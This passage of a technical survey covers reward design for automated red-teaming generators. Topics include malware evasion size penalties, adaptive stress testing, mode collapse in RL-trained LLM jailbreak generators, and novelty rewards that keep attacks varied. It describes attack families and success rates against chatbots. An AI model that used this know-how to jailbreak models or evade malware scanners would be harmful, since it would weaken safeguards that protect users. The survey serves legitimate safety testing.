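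Trimming removes the need to set a trade-off between evasion and the number of bytes changed, but it requires extra queries to the target. It also works only on attacks the generator has already found. Without a size penalty to guide it, a search may settle on one large change and never find a small change of a different kind.

Testers should report the size of the change and the success rate separately, because the two measures can rank defences differently. Starting from 1,000 malicious files and trimming its changes, MAB-Malware found one-byte changes that evaded one commercial antivirus product for 33 files, a second for 32 and a third for 3. No change this small evaded either of the two machine-learning classifiers. Overall, however, MAB-Malware evaded the classifiers on 74 and 98 per cent of files, compared with 32 to 48 per cent for the commercial products.

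### Unlikely disturbances in simulated driving

A driving simulation often has no original input to edit, so adaptive stress testing (AST) measures the size of a change as a departure from the simulation's model of normal behaviour. In that model, pedestrians mostly walk straight ahead and sensor readings are mostly close to correct. At each time step, the generator picks a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading, and the target reacts.

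Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so they reward each step with the logarithm of its probability, and maximising the sum of the logarithms also maximises the product. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the same approach for maritime systems.

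Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The reward has three cases:

- 0, if the car hits the pedestrian
- −A − B × (distance between car and pedestrian), if time runs out without a collision
- −M(a), at every other step

A is 100,000 and B is 10,000. (The paper calls them α and β and gives them negative values, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. Positive values fit its stated aim.) M(a) is the Mahalanobis distance between the chosen disturbance a and the average disturbance μ:

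M(a) = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each part of the disturbance normally varies and whether the parts vary together. If they vary independently, the penalty is calculated by dividing each part's departure from its average by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. For example, a pedestrian's sideways acceleration might have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the forward acceleration one of 0.5, both with an average of zero. A sideways acceleration of 0.3 then has a penalty of 3, because people rarely veer like that, while a forward acceleration of 0.3 has a penalty of only 0.6. Both at once have a penalty of √(9 + 0.36) = 3.06.

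M ranks single disturbances correctly but distorts comparisons between sequences, because the log-probability in a normal distribution falls by M²/2 rather than M. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used an earlier version of the reward with log(1 + M), which distorts these comparisons further. The table compares one violent push with three mild ones over three steps.

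| Charge per step | One push with M = 3 | Three pushes with M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| M²/2 (true log-probability) | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| M | 3 | 3 |
| log(1 + M) | 1.39 | 2.08 |

The three mild pushes are more probable, but a penalty of M is the same for both sequences, and a penalty of log(1 + M) is smaller for the violent one. A generator trained with either penalty may therefore return a failure that isn't the most probable one.

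The penalty helped expose a real flaw in the car tested by Koren and colleagues, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. In one of three scenarios, a pedestrian who simply kept walking was enough to cause a collision, and the best sequence had a total penalty of only 1.7. The best sequences in the other two scenarios had penalties of 62 and 52. The team blamed the pedestrian for both of those collisions, which gave the car's designers nothing to fix. The team proposed changing the definition of failure to count only collisions caused by the car.

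### When doing nothing earns the most

A charge for size can make it best for the generator to leave the input alone. Take a reward of success − w_p × size, and an edit of size d that raises the chance of success by s. The edit changes the expected reward by

s − w_p × d

which is positive only when w_p is below s/d. With s = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the threshold is 1.5. At a weight of 1, the edit gains 0.1. At a weight of 2 it loses 0.1, so the generator does better by making no edit. In RL-ATTACK's terms, the threshold corresponds to an α of 0.4, and any lower value would make this edit a loss.

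If several edits are available, the generator stops making edits only when the weight exceeds the highest s/d among them. Below that point, the weight determines which edit earns the highest reward. The next table adds a larger edit with s = 0.8 and d = 0.8.

| w_p | No edit | Small edit | Large edit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Large edit |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | Small edit |
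| 2 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.80 | No edit |

The preference switches from the large edit to the small one at a weight of about 0.83. A Pareto search keeps good attacks of every size, so it doesn't require a single weight.

Rewards for similarity have the same weakness. If Vijayaraghavan and Roy's target gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the unchanged text earns 0.05 for the attack and the full 0.75 for similarity, a total of 0.80. An edit that lowers the probability to 0.90 and keeps both similarities at 0.9 earns 0.10 for the attack and 0.675 for similarity, a total of 0.775. The edit makes the target less confident in the correct label but earns less than leaving the text unchanged.

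The danger is greatest early in training, when few edits succeed and s is small. It is also high when success depends on a combination of edits. If two edits of size 0.1 always succeed together but do nothing separately, the pair is worth making at any penalty weight below 5, but a generator that tries them one at a time receives only the penalty.

Carlini and Wagner ran into the same problem in continuous form. Their search leaves the original image only if the slope of the attack loss is steeper than 1/c, which is the s/d rule for a very small edit. When they based the loss on the network's output probabilities, the slope was about one millionth near the original image and about one half near a finished attack. A c large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large near the end, and distance had too little effect on the search. Losses based on the network's raw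 scores, before they are converted to probabilities, worked much better because those scores change at a nearly constant rate throughout the search.

The average size of the change can make an attack that often fails look better than one that always succeeds. When Carlini and Wagner aimed for the hardest wrong label for each image, attacks using one probability-based loss succeeded only 24 per cent of the time, with an average distance of 3.55. Attacks using the best raw-score loss always succeeded, with an average of 6.03. The first average is smaller only because it leaves out the images on which the attack failed.

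AST avoids the problem by imposing a very large penalty for failing to find a collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the general rule that even a very unlikely failure must earn more than no failure, and for the aircraft system the penalty for finding no failure is infinite. In the crossing example, which runs for up to 50 steps, doing nothing would be the better option only if M averaged more than 2,000 per step, assuming later steps count as much as earlier ones. The term for the distance between car and pedestrian also lets the generator learn from near misses. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) explains that the generator therefore first finds a failure and then makes it more probable.

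*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) penalises the share of words changed only after an altered text succeeds. Until then, the generator's reward is the relative fall in the target's confidence, so the penalty does not discourage it from continuing an unfinished attack.

### A penalty or a hard limit

A hard limit sets the largest permitted change and applies no penalty below it. Any edit within the limit that raises the chance of success is worth making, so there is no do-nothing threshold. A limit also allows the same maximum change for every input. Under a fixed penalty weight, the generator leaves unchanged any input whose best s/d falls below the weight, and those are the inputs on which the target is most robust. Carlini and Wagner note that the right c gives the penalised problem the same best solution as the strict one, but they could search for c separately for each image.

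On the other hand, a limit gives the generator no reason to stay well below it. For the same fall in confidence, Roth and colleagues give a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.81 the same reward as one with 0.99. A paraphrase with 0.79 gets zero, as gibberish does. If most early attempts break the limit, the generator has as little to learn from as it does with a success flag against a strong target. A penalty still gives a near miss a higher reward than a hopeless attempt.

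Errors in the similarity score also affect penalties and limits differently. Under a penalty, every overestimate of similarity slightly increases the generator's reward. Under a limit, an overestimate matters only if it moves an attack past the threshold, but the generator then receives the whole success reward. The contrast phrases that Roth and colleagues had to ban were an exploit of this kind, since paraphrases containing them could pass every test and receive the full reward.

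Designers can combine a limit with a penalty. Sabir and colleagues reject texts that contain too many spelling or grammar errors, or that stray too far from the original meaning, before they query the target. They then penalise successful texts for the share of words changed. More generally, a limit suits essential requirements, such as that a modified program still runs, since a broken program is useless as a test even if it evades the scanner. A penalty suits quantities such as the number of words changed, where less is better but no particular value is essential. The choice also affects variety, because a limit lets the generator try anything new within it, while a penalty pulls every attack back towards its original.

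## Why rewarding success alone narrows the attacks

The success score and the size penalty both rate each attack by itself, so neither rewards an attack for differing from previous ones. In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that their generator had converged on a narrow set of framings during training. In two studies that November, Tava measured this kind of narrowing and looked for its cause. The mathematics of the training objective partly explains the results.

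### The policy that training aims for

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref). At the best possible policy, moving a sliver of probability from one attack to another can't improve the objective. An extra sliver must therefore be worth the same on every attack x:

R(x) − β × log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) − β = a constant

Solving for π(x) gives the optimal policy,

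π*(x) = π_ref(x) × exp(R(x) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the starting policy with each attack reweighted by an exponential function of its reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, divide the probability of one output by that of another, which removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

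Suppose a generator chooses between two families of attack that are equally likely at the start. The first succeeds 62 per cent of the time and the second 52 per cent, rates that Tava measured for two groups of attacks late in a training run. At the optimum, the generator produces the first family exp(0.1/β) times as often as the second. That is 2.7 times as often at a β of 0.1, the weight in Bullwinkel and colleagues' generator, 148 times at the 0.02 that Liu and colleagues used, and 4.9 × 10⁸ times at Tava's 0.005. A tester would still want to know about the second family, because it works more than half the time.

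*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every option keeps a probability above zero. That is correct, but at a β of 0.005 a tester would have to draw about half a billion attacks to expect one from the weaker family.

For the weaker family to make up a quarter of the output, β would have to be about 0.09. But Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that under any fixed β, a large enough gap in reward puts nearly all the probability on one strategy. A high β can also limit accuracy. In mathematics training, *PrAg-PO* (2026) raised β to 0.04, which delayed collapse but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly finds that the penalty preserves some variety if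 the starting model is reasonably capable, but reduces accuracy in training.

Equal success rates don't guarantee variety either. The exponential factor is then 1 for any β, so a family that starts out fifty times rarer than another stays fifty times rarer. If the rare family succeeds ten percentage points more often, it becomes the more common one only when β is below 0.1 / log 50, or about 0.026. A low β can therefore make a rare but effective family common, but it can also make a slightly less effective one very rare.

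### Why a real run differs from the ideal

The formula describes an ideal optimum and doesn't predict the result of a few dozen updates. A generator can't learn from attacks it never samples. GRPO also rescales the reward by dividing it by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the two families are equally common and succeed 62 and 52 per cent of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the gap between the families doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while β stays the same.

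GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's usual estimate of the KL penalty may in effect penalise D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two policies swapped. In that case the optimal policy is β × π_ref(x) / (Λ − R(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula also favours the better family, but far less steeply.

A more basic objection is that the ratio exp(0.1/β) treats a family as one option with a 62 per cent chance of success. If each text always succeeds or always fails, every successful text has a reward of 1, whichever family it belongs to. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy becomes the starting model with its failures filtered out. The two families would then appear in a nearly even ratio of 62 to 52.

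The table gives the ideal ratio of the better family to the weaker one under each set of assumptions.

| β | Family as one choice, usual penalty | Family as one choice, swapped penalty | Each text always succeeds or always fails, usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.005 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 40 | 1.2 |

The last column matters for Tava's experiments, because the target there always chose the most likely next token. If the target didn't change, a given text would therefore succeed every time or never, and a perfect learner could have kept both families. The ideal optimum alone can't explain a collapse in such a run.

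Dymetman's explanation is that a real model can't reproduce the filtered distribution exactly, so training selects among imperfect versions of it. In a toy example with three valid outputs and two invalid ones, one policy keeps the starting model's proportions among the valid outputs and is valid 93 per cent of the time. Another puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output and is valid 98 per cent of the time. With Dymetman's numbers, the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064, because the five-point gain in validity then outweighs the loss of variety.

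The path of training can also favour whatever is already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that chooses directly among outcomes, with no KL penalty. If p is an outcome's probability and A its advantage (here the reward minus the average reward), the log of the ratio between outcomes a and b changes at the rate

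p_a × A_a − p_b × A_b

Suppose family a makes up 30 per cent of attacks and family b 20 per cent, and both always succeed, while the other half of the attacks always fail. The average reward is 0.5, so both families have an advantage of 0.5. Multiplying each family's share by its advantage gives 0.15 for a and 0.10 for b, so the gap between them widens at a rate of 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. Family a pulls ahead, although it is no better than b, because it appears in more samples and so receives more of the updates. The gap widens faster at first, as family a's growing lead brings it an even larger share of the updates, then more slowly as failures become rare and the advantages shrink.

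Sinha and colleagues correct for this by dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in its group. The correction would do almost nothing if applied to whole attack texts, because sixteen different texts each have a frequency of one in sixteen. A designer would first have to sort the attacks into families.

### More varied words, same strategies

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to stop the collapse by controlling entropy, a measure of how evenly the generator spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They trained three generators for 200 steps against GPT-4.1. The first had no entropy control. The second received a bonus when the entropy of its first few tokens fell too low, since an attack's opening largely determines its strategy. The third used on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), which rescales individual tokens' contributions to the update to keep overall entropy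 steady. Each generator then wrote eight attacks for every test goal.

| | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| ASR | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Word overlap among attacks on one goal | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance among them | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. It was also hard to tune, because raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the output incoherent. In the samples the researchers read, the generators without control and with OPEFO nearly always framed the request as fiction. The one with the bonus added several professional settings, but the researchers still considered these variations on a single strategy. They concluded that a remedy has to reward varied strategies instead of varied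 tokens.

The comparison leaves out the untrained generator, so it shows how little the two remedies helped but not how much variety training had removed. The reward also included a score for the attack text, which counted half as much as success. That score included a requirement to follow an assigned strategy, which may have contributed to the narrowness.

Narrow attacks can also leave gaps in a target trained to resist them. In separate runs, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the target as well as the generator. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 18.8 to 4.7 per cent. On a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which the generator had not written, it fell only from 39.3 to 24.0 per cent. The team suggests that the generator's limited range may explain the smaller fall.

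### Measuring the loss of variety

Tava's first study provides the missing baseline, with a success flag as the only reward. The generator was Qwen2.5-14B, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. For each update, the generator wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 training goals. After every second generator update, the target trained on successful attacks, with a refusal as the preferred reply. Each of the three runs used a different random seed and included 24 generator updates and 12 target updates.

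After every update, the generator also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other goals, and Tava scored them against the original target, so that changes in the target would not affect the comparison. The main measure was attack diversity retention (ADR):

ADR = average distance between the trained generator's attacks on the same goal / the same average for the untrained generator

The distance is the cosine distance between embeddings, averaged over all pairs of attacks on each goal and then over goals. An ADR of 1 means training left the spread unchanged. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, for an ADR of 0.60.

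Before training began, Tava set a criterion for calling the attacks less diverse. ADR and its whole 95 per cent confidence interval had to be below 0.75, and the generator had to remain effective, with a success rate at least ten percentage points above its starting level. No run met the criterion at the checks after 8 and 16 updates. All three did after 24, on a fresh set of attacks:

| Run | ADR | Length-matched ADR | Success of the first attack on each goal, before and after |
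|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% → 77% |

By the end of training, all three generators reached every goal within eight attempts (ASR@8), compared with 15–23 per cent of goals before training. A tester who tracked only success would have seen steady improvement and missed the rise in near-duplicates, whose share among attacks on the same goal grew from 0–5 per cent to 13–21 per cent.

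ADR rose before it declined. In the first run, it reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates. Early training can evidently widen the search before narrowing it, so a short trial might mislead.

Part of the fall in variety reflects longer attacks. By the end, the average attack was between 1.2 and 2.1 times its original length, and longer texts tended to be closer together even before training. Tava therefore also compared pairs of similar length, which gave the higher figures in the table. The confidence intervals for these figures all extend above 0.75 but stay below 1. Variety still falls after matching for length, but the size of the fall is less certain. The matching is also rough, because most of the late attacks were in the longest of three length bands, which had no upper limit.

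The mix of strategies changed too. Tava labelled each successful attack automatically with the closest of seven families. The table combines the three runs.

| Family | Untrained generator | First three updates | Last three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 0% | 14% | 63% |
| Format transformation | 65% | 53% | 16% |
| Instruction override | 30% | 17% | 8% |
| The other four families | 5% | 16% | 13% |

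The first column is based on 20 successes and the last on 5,616. The first run ended with 79 per cent of successful attacks using hypothetical framing, while the third ended with four families each making up between 17 and 32 per cent. Yet these two runs had almost the same ADR, so a generator can lose variety within each family even when it doesn't settle on a single family.

The experiment's stopping point weakens the statistics. Tava decided to stop partly for budget reasons, but only after seeing that the intervals for all three runs were below 0.75 at update 22. Stopping after a favourable reading makes the intervals look more certain than they are. ADR fluctuated enough for this to matter, recovering from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates in the first run before falling again. The final check used fresh attacks, but they came from the same generators and goals, and Tava did not run the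 planned test on held-out goals.

In mathematics training, a loss of variety can eventually lower the score. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy fall abruptly after a period of apparent success across two model families and five training methods. They argue that solving varied problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. An attack generator may lose variety without its score ever falling, because one framing can work for many different goals.

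### Testing six explanations

Tava's first study had no comparison condition, so it couldn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the changing target. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) repeated the original set-up and added two comparison runs, one with the target frozen and one with the generator's learning rate halved. All three runs used the same success-only reward.

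| | Co-trained | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Share of attacks that succeeded at iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Share of attacks that succeeded at iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

An iteration is one generator update. Tava used these runs and the records of the three earlier ones to assess six possible causes.

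| Possible cause | How it would narrow the attacks | Tava's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Target adaptation | The target learns to refuse some attacks, so fewer kinds still work | Delays narrowing and isn't needed for it |
| Success edge | Some kinds of attack work better from the start | Present in every run, source unknown |
| Reward reinforcement | Successful attacks become more likely, so the next batch contains more of them | Consistent with the records, not tested directly |
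| Row cap | Each update uses at most 512 attacks, and the selection might be skewed | Ruled out |
| Update size | A few very large updates push the generator into a narrow region | Ruled out as the main cause |
| Measurement | Longer attacks or quirks of the embedding lower ADR | Length explains part of the fall |

The main evidence against target adaptation as the cause of the narrowing is the frozen-target run, where ADR fell below 0.75 at iteration 10, six iterations earlier than in the co-trained run. Faster progress doesn't fully explain the difference. When 50 to 60 per cent of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.64 with the frozen target and 0.87 with co-training, though each average covers only a few checkpoints. Co-training may have delayed the narrowing by making old attacks less reliable for a while, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect. The target's updates were also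 small, so training it more intensively might have a different effect.

Halving the learning rate slowed both the rise in success and the narrowing of the attacks. The run still lost 29.5 per cent of its original spread by iteration 24, although none of its updates was especially large. Large updates may still have given the frozen-target run a head start. Its second update moved the generator far from the starting model, with an average KL estimate of 2,562, compared with less than 3 for most updates.

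The row cap was easier to dismiss, because the average distance between attacks selected for training was 98 to 101 per cent of the average between all valid attacks on the same goals.

Rewarding success narrows the output only if the successful attacks are more alike than the attacks as a whole. Tava checked this for all 72 updates in the three earlier runs, and in every one the average distance between attacks was smaller among the successes than among all valid attacks. In the first three updates, it was 73 to 87 per cent as large, depending on the run. A random subset would have the same average distance as the full set, so random selection wouldn't produce this difference. But the 72 comparisons come from only three generators, each of which changed gradually, so they provide much weaker evidence than 72 independent comparisons would.

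Tava also compared each new attack with its nearest neighbour among the previous iteration's attacks on the same goal. Over iterations 2 to 12, attacks whose neighbour had succeeded were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than the rest. This difference was the same with a frozen target, and it did not shrink noticeably after the target was updated.

In the co-trained run, most attacks gradually came to start the same way. The most common four-word opening appeared in 7 to 16 per cent of training attacks during iterations 7 to 11, and in 83 to 88 per cent during the last four iterations. Over the last six iterations, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62 per cent of the time and the others 52 per cent, which are the rates used in the example above.

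Group-relative advantages help explain why the takeover continued. Once one pattern dominates a group, its success rate largely determines the group average, so an alternative that works half the time can become less likely. For example, if 85 per cent of a group uses the common opening and succeeds 62 per cent of the time, while the rest succeed 52 per cent of the time, the group average is 60.5 per cent. The common attacks then have an average advantage of only +0.03, and the others have −0.17. Tava recorded a similar pattern. The common opening had a clearly positive advantage at first, but from iteration 17 its advantage was near zero, while the alternatives had advantages between −0.12 and −0.18 for several iterations.

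The records don't show that the edge caused the takeover. A generator may execute a pattern better because it has practised it more, so the concentration may have caused part of the ten-point gap. Tava did not measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the earlier runs, how overrepresented a family was among successes barely predicted how much it grew in the next iteration, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.15. The success edge may also come from the judge, since a single classifier decided every success and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

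Each condition had only one run, and chance differences were large. The co-trained and frozen-target runs had identical settings until the first target update, but their ADRs already differed by 0.16 at that point, so chance may explain part of the gap at iteration 12. The fall in all three runs by iteration 24 is better supported, though both results depend on one embedding model, and a measure based on word overlap showed no comparable fall. Adjusting for length raised the final ADRs to 0.68 for co-training, 0.57 for the frozen target and 0.84 for the half learning rate, where it removed about half of the fall.

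Every run used the same reward, so the experiments did not test whether a different one would have kept the attacks varied. Tava proposes testing a reward that includes a term for how much the attacks differ from each other. This term would have to offset the advantage of the common opening, since attacks that used it succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often.

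## Rewarding distance from earlier attacks

A success reward is as large for the thousandth attack with the same opening as for the first. Adding a novelty term makes the total reward fall as similar attacks accumulate, until a different attack receives a higher reward. The term needs an archive of earlier attacks, a measure of distance between attacks, and a rule for combining the distances into one score.

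### Novelty search

The best-known rule comes from evolutionary computation, which searches by varying the best of a population of candidates. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed ranking candidates by novelty alone, without regard to how close they came to the goal. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μ_k:

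ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

The neighbours come from the archive and the current population. A candidate in a crowded region has close neighbours and a low score.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze, defining the distance between two candidates as the distance between the points where their robots ended up. The harder of two mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a reward for getting close drew the search into them. Search with that reward solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, compared with 4 for random selection and 39 for novelty search.

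They set k to 15 and admitted a candidate to the archive only if its novelty exceeded a threshold, except for one in a thousand chosen at random regardless of novelty. They lowered the threshold by 5 per cent if they added none of 2,500 consecutive candidates, and raised it by 20 per cent if they added more than four.

Novelty search can also fail when the search space is unbounded. When Lehman and Stanley (2011) removed two outer walls of the maze in *Abandoning Objectives*, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 when they rewarded closeness to the goal. The robot could now reach new places by wandering into the empty space outside the maze. Text is also unbounded, which is why Beutel and colleagues' generator could raise its diversity score by padding attacks with arbitrary words. In an attack generator, the success and size terms have to limit the search.

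How well novelty search works also depends on how each candidate is described. In another test, Lehman and Stanley recorded only how far each robot finished from the goal. Two robots on opposite sides of the goal could then count as identical, and novelty search solved the original hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

Novelty search has no preference for improving a solution once it has found one, so attack generators normally combine novelty with success.

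### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

Hong and colleagues based their novelty reward on research on curiosity in reinforcement learning, where a learner receives a bonus for reaching new situations. They argued that earlier generators repeated themselves because maximising success makes the policy settle on a few attacks that work, and nothing in the reward favours new ones. Even a policy that still chooses at random can keep choosing among the same few attacks.

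They addressed the first problem with an entropy bonus and the second with two novelty terms. The generator maximises the average of

R − β × log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) − λ_E × log π(x) + λ_1 × B_words(x) + λ_2 × B_meaning(x)

R is the judged toxicity of the target's reply, from 0 to 1. The third term, the entropy bonus, is larger for less probable attacks. With λ_E at 0.01, as in the paper, an attack that the generator writes once in 1,000 tries gets a bonus of 0.07.

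The bonus also weakens the influence of the starting model, which may be bad at attacking. With a KL penalty alone, the theoretical optimum keeps the starting model's ratio between any two equally rewarded families of attacks. The bonus raises that ratio to the power β / (β + λ_E). Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001, so the power is 1/11, and a family that starts out fifty times rarer than another ends up only 1.4 times rarer. But an even spread over all possible texts would be mostly nonsense. In their chatbot experiments, they also penalised every generator for text that a detector classified as gibberish.

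The two novelty terms compare an attack with every earlier attack in the run:

- B_words is minus the attack's Self-BLEU score, which measures how many of its short word sequences also occur in the earlier attacks.
- B_meaning is minus the average cosine similarity between the attack's embedding and theirs.

The paper prints B_meaning as a sum, but the team justifies its choice of weight by saying the term has the same range as R, which is true only of an average. Both weights, λ_1 and λ_2, were 1.

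The generator was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which was very small even at the time. One target was a version of GPT-2 that continued film reviews, and two others were instruction-following models. Over three runs per method, the novelty terms made the attacks on the film-review model more varied without reducing the share that succeeded. On the instruction-following models, they increased both variety and success. The team suggests that wider exploration helped on these models because successful attacks were harder to find.

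When the researchers tested the terms separately, the entropy bonus slightly increased the variety of meaning but not of wording. The word-overlap term increased both, and all three terms together gave the most variety. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, also helped less than the novelty terms. The entropy bonus that Bullwinkel and colleagues later used had a similar weakness, as it produced more varied words within one strategy. Randomness makes the next attack less predictable, but judging whether that attack is new requires a record of earlier ones.

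The choice of what to record in the memory also matters. Hong and colleagues compared their method with an earlier reward for variety in the target's replies. In their published samples, the generator using the earlier reward kept asking nearly the same question, because the target answered it differently each time.

The generator's most striking result was against Llama 2, a chatbot that had given no toxic replies to an existing set of test prompts. The generator found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier judged toxic. In a pilot study, 16 people with five minutes each made 100 attempts in total and found none. But the four examples in the paper's main text are all harmless questions that drew muddled corrections from the chatbot, and the classifier rated three of the replies more than 80 per cent likely to be toxic. Some of the 196 may therefore be classifier errors.

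Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, reran the comparison with a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions as both generator and target. They measured variety among the successful attacks only:

| Reward | ASR | Variety of wording | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a KL penalty | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hong and colleagues' reward | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
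| Zhao and colleagues' reward | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Variety of wording is one minus the Self-BLEU score. Without a novelty term in the reward, the successful attacks were almost identical. Adding one made them more varied and lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

### Novelty stagnation

Zhao and colleagues also found a flaw in averaging distance over the whole history. Suppose the generator writes an attack far from everything in an archive of N attacks, and then writes it again. The copy is at distance 0 from the original and as far from the others as the original was, so its average distance is N / (N + 1) times the original's. The score falls by about 1 per cent with 100 earlier attacks and 0.01 per cent with 10,000, so the copy scores almost as high as the original. Zhao and colleagues call this novelty stagnation,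 and show that the fall for an exact copy can never exceed 2 / (N + 1) on the cosine scale.

Their remedy is to return to nearest neighbours:

B_meaning(x) = −(1/k) × [sum of the cosine similarities between x and its k nearest earlier attacks]

Adding 1 turns this into Lehman and Stanley's formula with cosine distance, and the constant doesn't change what the generator learns. Zhao and colleagues set k to 16. Each new copy replaces the most distant of the nearest neighbours, so after 16 copies the score is at its minimum, however large the archive. The table shows how far the score falls as copies accumulate, assuming that the 16 nearest neighbours were equally distant at first.

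| Score | Fall after 1 copy | Fall after 16 copies | Copies needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 100 attacks | 1% | 14% | 100 |
| Average over 10,000 attacks | 0.01% | 0.16% | 10,000 |
| Average over the 16 nearest | 6% | 100% | 8 |

The word-overlap term doesn't stagnate in this way, because a single earlier copy of an attack matches all of its word sequences. But in a very large archive, most ordinary phrases have already occurred somewhere, so even an attack with a new idea may score low.

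Averaging has another weakness, whatever the size of the archive. The average cosine similarity to a set of attacks depends only on the average direction of their embeddings, so archives with the same average give the same scores, however their attacks are arranged. In an extreme case, half the archive points east and half points west. A copy of an eastern attack is at distance 0 from one half and 2 from the other, for an average of 1. An attack pointing north, where the archive has none, also averages 1 because it is at distance 1 from every archived attack. The nearest-neighbour score is 0 for the copy and 1 for the new attack.

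This may explain why, in Zhao and colleagues' plots of the embeddings, the attacks moved mostly in one direction with Hong and colleagues' reward but spread more evenly with the nearest-neighbour reward.

The nearest-neighbour score rewards attacks unlike those already in the archive, but it does little to balance the families already there. Suppose 85 per cent of the archive belongs to one family of near-identical attacks and 15 per cent to another, and the two are 0.2 apart. The average distance to the whole archive is 0.03 for an attack in the common family and 0.17 for one in the rarer family, so a score based on that average rewards the generator more for writing the rarer kind. With 16 neighbours, the nearest-neighbour score is about 0 for both families, because each already has more than 16 members.

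The measured benefit is smaller than the argument would lead one to expect. Zhao and colleagues tested the change in both their own reward and Hong and colleagues' reward. The last column shows a scaled version of the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct attacks a sample contains. A higher score means more distinct attacks.

| Reward | Neighbours compared | ASR | Average embedding distance | Vendi score |
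|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | all | 44% | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| Hong and colleagues | 16 | 48% | 0.387 | 0.102 |
| Zhao and colleagues | all | 69% | 0.411 | 0.117 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 16 | 69% | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 | 68% | 0.388 | 0.113 |

Zhao and colleagues' generator achieved the largest average distance when it compared attacks with all earlier ones, but that version directly rewards this distance. Comparing with sixteen neighbours gave the highest Vendi score, but the lead of 0.006 is smaller than the standard error over three runs. The gain for Hong and colleagues' reward is clearer, though still uncertain. Most of Zhao and colleagues' overall advantage may therefore come from their other change, which treats success as a threshold to reach instead of a quantity to maximise.

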